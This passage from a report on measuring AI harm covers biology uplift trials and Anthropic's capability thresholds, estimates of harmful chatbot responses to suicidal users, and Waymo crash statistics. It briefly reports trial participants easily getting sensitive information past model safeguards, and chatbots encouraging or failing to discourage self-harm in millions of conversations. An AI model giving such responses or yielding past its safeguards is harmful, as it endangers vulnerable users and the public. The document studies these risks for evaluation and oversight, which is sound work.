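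| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory | 0.79 times the success rate with AI (0.24–2.62) |

Part of the disagreement arises because the largest possible gain depends on how well people do without AI. A fourfold gain is possible only where they get a quarter or less right. In the cell-growing task, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so even if everyone using AI had succeeded, the gain would have been only 1.8 times. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks, but a ratio of test scores and a ratio of laboratory successes mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly avoids "uplift" in naming studies because the word doesn't specify what the researchers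 measured or how. Two Anthropic trials of the same model, Claude Opus 4, produced published uplift figures of 2.53 and 1.82.

The usual explanation for the rest of the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only through hands-on practice. One piece of evidence is that both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. They use AI heavily, but it helps them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests, based on the two big trials together, that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work.

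Poor manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to, though. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at a planning step in one of the three core tasks, which needs only a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as having made the right choice. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from a model and lacked the knowledge to spot it. Of the 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

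### A result about the models of 2025

If bad advice caused much of the failure, better models should produce more uplift even if beginners' lab skills are no better. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they respond better to badly written questions. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore doesn't apply to current systems, and Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

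No trial of similar size has yet tested novices in a laboratory with the models of late 2026. The newest evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. These tasks are closer to real work than a quiz, but the benchmark does not involve beginners. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used a randomly assigned older or newer model to speed up a piece of software. Those using Claude Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those using Claude Opus 4.6 made in eight. The task was unrelated to biology, but even Opus 4.6 was newer than any model the Boston novices had used.

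In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection also tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. This is a sensible way to measure what one release adds to what people can already get, though it can't show how much help both models give. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

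### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues wanted a biological threshold to match the one they had proposed for cyberattacks, but concluded that the evidence was too thin. They kept the same formula but counted harm in casualties instead of dollars. Complaints, surveys and break-ins provide at least some check on each of the formula's three terms for cybercrime, but the researchers found no such check for any of them in biology. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical.

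Company records may eventually provide some evidence about attempted attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. But suspicious use includes much more than attempted attacks, and a company's records cover only its own customers.

Anterola and colleagues focus on the chance of success, which they divide into six stages from planning to avoiding detection. There is no benchmark that covers all six stages, still has room for models to improve, and has been checked by several organisations. There are also no agreed estimates of how much AI helps at the physical and hands-on stages, where Anterola and colleagues think most attempts would fail. Existing tests concentrate on planning and knowledge, where models already score very well.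 The laboratory trial covers only some of the hands-on skills, and it provided participants with equipment and materials.

They do sketch what a threshold would look like once specialists had supplied those estimates. It would be met if a simulation showed that AI had, for example, doubled the chance of a complete attack succeeding, mostly by helping with the difficult physical stages. They exclude gains in planning because they expect these wouldn't change the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain so hard.

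Better planning can raise expected harm even when the physical stages are much harder. An attempt must succeed at every stage, so doubling the chance of success at one stage doubles the chance of success overall. Suppose the planning stages succeed half the time and the physical stages once in a hundred. An attempt would then succeed once in 200 times, or once in 100 with perfect planning. A successful attack would still be unlikely, but the expected harm would have doubled. Better planning stops mattering only when attackers already plan successfully nearly every time, and a model's high benchmark score doesn't establish that they do.

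### How Anthropic judged its own models

Companies have to make release decisions without such a number. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records that the company revised the higher threshold shortly before the judgements below.

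Anthropic judged this autumn that none of the models it assessed had reached CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model on 1 September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

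These judgements affect who can use which version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. How well such safeguards work is a separate question from what the model can do. In the computer-based trial, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite those models' safeguards.

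The reasoning about Opus 5.5 illustrates why judgements of this kind may not anticipate a sudden jump in capability. Comparing a model with its predecessor and looking for the same weaknesses works well while progress is gradual, but less well when a model improves suddenly in an area where earlier models gave no cause for concern.

Anthropic's earlier uplift trials were too imprecise to help much. Anterola and colleagues report that experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of a limit of 2 the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance.

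### Should uplift trials be standard?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should run uplift trials routinely and that regulators should expect them. Companies already define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people, so they should measure that help directly, using methods similar enough for outsiders to compare the results. Each trial should test people alone, the model alone and the two together. Safety institutes would register the plans in advance, confidentially where necessary, which would make it harder to hide or reinterpret a bad result.

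One objection to these trials is their cost. Participants in the Boston trial spent more than 22,000 paid hours in the laboratory, and the result still did not establish whether AI had doubled their success. Researchers can learn more from each participant by scoring progress through the steps as well as final success, as Hong and colleagues recommend. Outside funding also raises the question of independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though it had no authority over the trial's design.

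Delay is harder to fix with money. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session, and two of the companies had released new models before the trial ended. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the estimate is worrying. This would be quick, but there are still few trials to fit the formula to, and the best two give different results on how far a good benchmark score translates into help for a beginner.

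Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, which limits what any trial can measure. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to show that results on a harmless task predict results on other, similar tasks. They suggest that the prediction should explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results, a low bar because it would leave most of the variation unexplained. Researchers can only check the prediction against other harmless tasks, so specialists still have to judge how far the results apply to a real weapon.

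## Chatbot conversations about self-harm, measured by usage data and incident counts

Biological attacks are too rare to count, but people talk to chatbots about suicide and self-harm every day, so a monitoring body can study real events. It can use public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news reports, or the figures that chatbot companies publish about their users. For the United States in 2025, the databases contain a handful of cases, while company figures imply about four million conversations in which a chatbot responded badly.

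### How an event gets into a database

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, and volunteers supply its reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them. Human editors decide what to accept. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to look for a specific event, a harm or near miss, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. When a lawsuit or follow-up article concerns an event already on file, editors add it to the existing record instead of opening a new one.

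The AI Incident Database counts each incident once, regardless of how much harm it caused. In mid-November 2026, its front page showed incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance scam in which prosecutors say a gang used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and incident 1825, in which a self-driving bus in Japan hit a stone wall and nobody was hurt.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger because it sorts the news automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day sends the monitor clusters of stories about AI, and language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard or neither. The methodology gives two figures for new entries, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. The list grew from about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026 to about 19,565 on 2 December,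 or 29 a day, which fits the higher figure.

Automatic sorting makes the monitor fast but inflates its totals. It gathers articles about an event for four days, and any later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. This is a serious problem for counting deaths by suicide, which may return to the news months later when a family sues. The monitor's hazard category also covers much more than near misses. On 2 December 2026, it included a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity and a talk that the Greek prime minister gave to students about deepfakes. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the monitor, they found that 5,312 of its 14,530 entries were hazards. The headline total includes hazards, although users can filter them out.

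Both databases nevertheless miss most of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the cases that reached each filter got through, only one in 64 would reach the database.

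These filters help explain why the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Atherton and McGregor expect theirs to also favour wealthy countries and prominent companies, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, had a similar bias towards large companies. Victims' own accounts can also be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than directly from a child.

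Pooling databases doesn't solve this, because they draw on many of the same stories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from three of them without removing duplicates, so one event could appear several times.

### Why the totals keep rising

The AI Incident Database added 101 records from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That is a rise of 47%, but some of the events were old ones that editors had only just processed. The rest of the increase could come from more use of AI, more reporting, or more dangerous systems.

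The share of incidents that newspapers report can rise or fall as AI use grows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that public interest in AI grows with its use, which raises the share, but that single failures stop being news as AI becomes routine, which lowers it. The proposal suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, in which case the databases understate how fast harm is growing.

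The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share does not measure how often incidents occur relative to use. A boom in articles about AI share prices would lower it without making any chatbot safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a stage for harms with no recorded incidents, which it interprets as a limit on detection, not as proof of safety.

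### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes by borrowing from epidemiology, where researchers also work with incomplete reports about populations of unknown size. They first write a four-part question so that everyone counts the same thing.

| Part of the question | In the self-harm case |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
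| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages them, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | One calendar year, here 2024 and then 2025 |

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure. Changing either would give a different but equally valid question, such as one about teenagers only or about companion apps that play a character.

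The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for both years and grades the evidence for each:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. If both trends are clear enough, a monitoring body can place the harm in one of four groups.

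| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

All other cases are "unclassifiable", including those where a trend is nearly flat. The labels describe the harm rate and the exposure, so total harm can grow while a problem is labelled "mitigating". Answering one question takes an hour or two, while SaferAI's expert panel took weeks or months to estimate one kind of cyberattack.

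### From 0.15% of users to 12 million conversations

There is no public count of the conversations that Mengesha and colleagues wanted to measure. Their main evidence is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an October announcement about how its chatbot handles people in distress. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people a week worldwide.

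Turning this percentage into a number of American conversations also requires the number of ChatGPT users, the share of them in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of all chatbot use.

| | January 2024 | January 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 300 million | 850 million |
| Of these, in the US (18%) | 25 million | 54 million | 153 million |
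| ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | 75% | 75% | 63% |
| **US weekly users of all chatbots** | **34 million** | **72 million** | **243 million** |

The first and last totals come from Mengesha and colleagues, who put ChatGPT's share at between about 75% and 60%. The 75% for January 2025 is an assumption, and the 63% is the value that reproduces their final total.

If use grew steadily between these dates, the average was 53 million users in 2024 and about 158 million in 2025:

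2024: 53 million × 0.15% × 52 weeks ≈ 4.1 million

2025: 158 million × 0.15% × 52 weeks ≈ 12.3 million

Mengesha and colleagues, who worked month by month, got about 4 million and 12 million. These figures count weeks in which a person had such a conversation, so someone who returns to the subject in ten different weeks counts ten times, no matter how many conversations they have each week.

To calculate the harm, they used OpenAI's tests of three versions of its model. They estimated that ChatGPT gave an undesired response in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 was released in August, and 8% after an update in October. Applying those percentages to the exposure, again assuming steady growth, gives the following.

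| Period | Conversations | Undesired responses | Conversations with an undesired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | **4.0 million** | **60%** | **2.4 million** |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| **2025** | **12.0 million** | **33%** | **4.0 million** |

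Total harm rose by two thirds, from 2.4 to 4 million, while the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, or roughly 0.55 of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the problem as mitigating, with medium confidence. Someone who looked only at total harm would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

The fall in the harm rate doesn't depend on the 0.15%. Harm is exposure times the percentage of undesired responses, so dividing it by exposure gives that percentage back. User numbers affect the rate only by determining how the 2025 conversations are spread over the year. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from three failure rates, all from one company.

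Comparing whole years also hides how much changed within 2025. On these assumptions, undesired responses rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 630,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 120,000 in December. Total harm was therefore slightly lower in December 2025 than in January 2024, even though the annual figure had risen. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

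### What the 58.6% means

Because the inputs are uncertain, Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation. They allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The simulation assigned 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

With the same inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and stays nearly flat in the rest. The 58.6% is lower because Mengesha and colleagues then apply a penalty for uncertainty about the direction, so it is not the probability that the rate fell. They subtract the share of draws in which the rate rises from the share in which it falls, which leaves about 68%. They split this between mitigating and escalating in proportion to the original draws, and assign everything else to unclassifiable.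 This is a cautious way to present a close result, but a policymaker who reads 58.6% as little better than even odds would be misled.

The ranges are rough judgements. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the weight on "mitigating" would drop below 40%, and about half the weight would be on "unclassifiable".

### What the databases show for the same two years

A language model searched the AI Incident Database for events that matched the question. It found two from 2024, both deaths by suicide, and 12 from 2025. It estimated that the 12 events represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

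Only six of the 12 were about individual people. Three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about a general pattern. Two of the composites produced nearly all the increase. One was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues note that the database and the company figures point in the same direction, but this is weak support because the database count is partly based on OpenAI's figure.

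The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A researcher who counted the raw entries would have reported a nearly tenfold rise based on four real cases.

Database editors exclude most of the four million responses on purpose. Atherton and McGregor advise against counting a harmful chatbot response as an incident merely because it is false or offensive. Editors look for signs that somebody relied on the response, suffered psychological injury or came close to harm. Studies that report a pattern without identifying cases belong in a separate category of "issues", which would keep most composite stories out of future counts. So the databases mainly record known deaths and injuries, while the estimate from company data counts bad responses, most of which no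 journalist could learn about.

### How reliable is the estimate?

The level of harm is much less certain than the trend. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so that its models would still have room to improve, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. But Mengesha and colleagues apply those rates to every conversation about suicide or self-harm, so four million is probably far too high.

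An error that affects both years by the same proportion does not change the trend in the harm rate, though. If chatbots fail only a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the tests, the number of undesired responses rose from 240,000 to 400,000, but the harm rate still fell by the same proportion as it would at the test failure rates. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in real traffic about self-harm fell by 65% with the new safeguards and the updated model, which is close to the 60% drop (from 20% to 8%) that Mengesha and colleagues assume.

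The earlier and larger drop, from 60% to 20%, has less support. The 60% is the rate for GPT-4o, the default model before GPT-5. OpenAI published no figures for the models that people used before GPT-4o, so part of 2024 is an extrapolation. When clinicians rated 630 responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be a reduction of 87%. If the clinicians' figure is right, the harm rate for the whole year fell by between a quarter and a third instead of by nearly half. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the definition of a bad response is uncertain.

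The estimate also treats OpenAI as typical of the market. By late 2025, ChatGPT's rivals had more than a third of chatbot use, and Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. If the rivals had made no progress, there would have been about 5.2 million undesired responses in 2025, and the harm rate would have fallen by 28%. The lack of comparable data matters most for companion apps. Character.AI, the largest, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. These apps tend to agree with whatever the user says. They are also popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the prominent suicide cases. The average across all users could improve while the risk to teenagers grew.

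The exposure estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI is trying to detect something rare. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The system surely misses some people too. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases but did not publish either error rate.

More fundamentally, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how often a possibly harmful event occurs, but not its average severity, which is also needed to calculate expected harm. OpenAI counts any response that does not fully meet its standards, not only those that encourage self-harm. Some people ignore a bad response, some find help elsewhere, and a few may come to serious harm. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so even when someone has died after long conversations with a chatbot, it is hard to know whether they would have lived if they had not used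 it.

They also leave out the help that chatbots provide, though they recognise that a full analysis would have to include it. Such help could be widespread. They cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 26.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT for such support despite their reservations about privacy. By the estimate above, about eight million conversations in 2025 received a good response and four million a bad one. Nobody has measured the average harm of a bad response or the average benefit of a good one, but on these figures the chatbots did net harm in 2025 only if that harm was more than twice the benefit. For 2024, when bad responses outnumbered good ones, the threshold is two thirds of the benefit.

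### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on deliberate harms and could not classify them. Drivers and chatbot users routinely leave records, but criminals do not announce their attempts and victims seldom report failed attacks, so exposure is almost impossible to observe.

Their cyberattack question was how many large financial firms suffered a data breach after an attack that used AI. The best source was an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. Its count of breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while its count for the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, and most of the breached firms were of unknown size, so the fall at large firms may not reflect a real decline. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that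 didn't.

A worse problem was that the data did not include the total number of attempted attacks. Nearly all the recorded incidents at large firms were successful breaches (96% in the later year), because firms tend to deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach. The data therefore can't show how often attacks succeed. Verizon's report also included information from Anthropic about 793 malicious users of its models, which adds to the count of attackers but doesn't show how many attacks they made on banks.

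Deepfake investment scams were slightly easier to trace. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and recorded losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though many victims cannot tell whether a video was fake. Most victims of consumer fraud never complain to an official body. Calculating a harm rate would also require knowing how many fraudulent approaches people received. About 96% of American adults use the internet and could receive one, but that percentage has hardly changed and does not measure how often scammers contact them. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that approaches grew faster than losses, which would make the trend mitigating, but they do not classify it because this is only a guess.

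Accidental harms can be just as hard to measure. Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors also could not be classified, because nobody keeps a full count of the facial recognition searches that American state and local police run. In all these cases, the finding identifies the figure a government would need to collect.

### What companies publish about use, and who can check it

Better estimates depend on data that companies hold. OpenAI and Anthropic have published broader studies of what people use their chatbots for, in which a model sorts conversations by topic and the company releases only totals. Microsoft took a similar approach to conversations it owns in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026). Its researchers removed identifying details, had a model write a short profile of each user from all of that person's conversations, and then had it assign every conversation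 to a subject area.

There are good reasons for this secrecy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their families and their worst moments, and these details can together identify someone even after names are removed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete chat histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program on each volunteer's device removed names and contact details before upload, but no automatic method could reliably remove the events of a person's life. The researchers therefore allow only academics to apply for part of the data, under an agreement that forbids attempts to identify anyone.

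But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a company's figures. They cannot examine the conversations behind OpenAI's 0.15% or see which ones its system missed. Mengesha and colleagues had to work partly from graphs and relative changes because OpenAI did not publish all of its failure rates as plain numbers. OpenAI also expects to keep revising its definitions and methods, so its future figures may not be comparable with these. And a company that looks less carefully for harm would seem safer, because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, spending more on detection can raise the number of cases a company reports even if nothing has become more harmful.

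Independent collections of conversations are too small or too selective to verify OpenAI's percentage. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained the histories of 300 ChatGPT users. If OpenAI's percentage is right, a group of that size would include, on average, fewer than one person a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would require observing around 67,000 users for a week. People who have written about suicide may also be less willing to share their histories with researchers.

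WildChat, a public collection of millions of chatbot conversations, is in principle large enough for a study of self-harm. Its creators offered free access to a chatbot to people who agreed to share their chats, so its users may differ from ordinary customers. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used WildChat, notes that the released version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. Leaving them out protects readers and users, but it may also remove some of the conversations that such a study would need.

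A public body could check the company figures without publishing anyone's conversations. Its staff could draw a random sample on the company's premises, have clinicians assess it, and release only the rates with their margins of error. The sample would have to include conversations that the company's system had not flagged, because otherwise the body could not estimate how many it misses.

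## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Researchers have most of the figures for driverless taxis that they lack for chatbots. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts the miles its cars drive and must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. States also keep records of human drivers' crashes and mileage, so analysts can measure harm with and without the system in the same unit, crashes per million miles.

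By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
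|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

On these figures, Waymo's marginal harm is therefore negative, with about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or three fewer per million miles. Luck cannot explain a gap this large. Even the last row, with only three crashes, is consistent with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. The counts include crashes that were other drivers' fault, and almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions.

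### How much depends on the human baseline

Waymo built its human baseline from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate by nearly half. It also gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

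The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This excluded minor crashes that human drivers don't report, so they didn't need to correct the human figures for underreporting. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 3% higher than the human rate, though this was based on only two crashes.

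The two studies agree on the overall result, but their human baselines differ greatly in one city. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human baseline | The same, without the underreporting correction | Institute's human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
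| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the last two columns are almost identical. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is more than three times the institute's, presumably because the institute averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave extra weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. Using the institute's baselines for these four cities, while keeping the underreporting correction, lowers the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 70%. Removing the correction as well lowers it to about 56%, but this understates the reduction because Waymo's own count includes injuries that the police never heard about. Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in every version of the calculation.

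Some of the difference arises because about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline, since it describes how people actually drive, but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, added a stricter comparison with people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in recent models.

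None of these checks is completely independent. Waymo's researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. The institute relied on Waymo's mileage and the companies' own crash accounts, and Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer on its page under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". However, Waymo publishes the data behind its results, so anyone can repeat the calculation with a different baseline.

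### What the law requires companies to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts three years from its date of issue. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a driverless car was involved and a vehicle needed towing. Driverless-car companies report their less serious crashes monthly.

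The duty to report starts when the company hears of the crash, for example through a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The company can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports. The probability that a serious crash is reported should therefore be close to one, whereas databases of chatbot incidents depend on volunteers and journalists.

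NHTSA has narrowed the duty to report crashes since 2021. Earlier versions of its order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and to report every driverless-car crash, however minor. NHTSA said in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), its request to extend the paperwork approval for the order, that it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway. It estimated that the changes would reduce companies' annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

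The monthly reports now cover crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and smaller ones in which the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle. By that description, a company need not report a light bump from behind that leaves a passenger with a sore neck but sends nobody to hospital. But Waymo says the order still covers every alleged injury. If Waymo no longer reports such cases, its injury rate looks slightly better than it is. However, companies must still report every airbag crash, and those fell just as much.

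A larger gap is that the order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and it was the only company for which Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate. In the same data, Waymo had 64 reportable driverless crashes and its former rival Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these counts which company's cars were more dangerous. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish mileage that would reveal it, so the published rates probably make the industry look safer than it is.

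Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report mileage by month and location. They also want cleaner data, because they had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before starting, and they consider reading every account unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically reliable comparison. The institute's data show how close it is. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, so the number to expect over Waymo's distance is:

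4,895 ÷ 222 billion × 271.3 million ≈ 6

The conclusion depends heavily on how many of those six happened.

| Fatal crashes observed | Chance of so few at the human rate | True rates consistent with the result, as a share of the human rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0–62% |
| 1 | 2% | 0–93% |
| 2 | 6% | 4–121% |
| 3 | 15% | 10–147% |

Waymo could conclude that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers if they had been in none or one, but not if they had been in two or three. The number is at most three, because Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, unless there are others for which Waymo has not obtained the police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the first 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

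In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 275 million miles would produce three deaths on average, and the chance of having none is e⁻³, or 5%. Test fleets were so small at the time that this distance seemed unattainable, but Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far.

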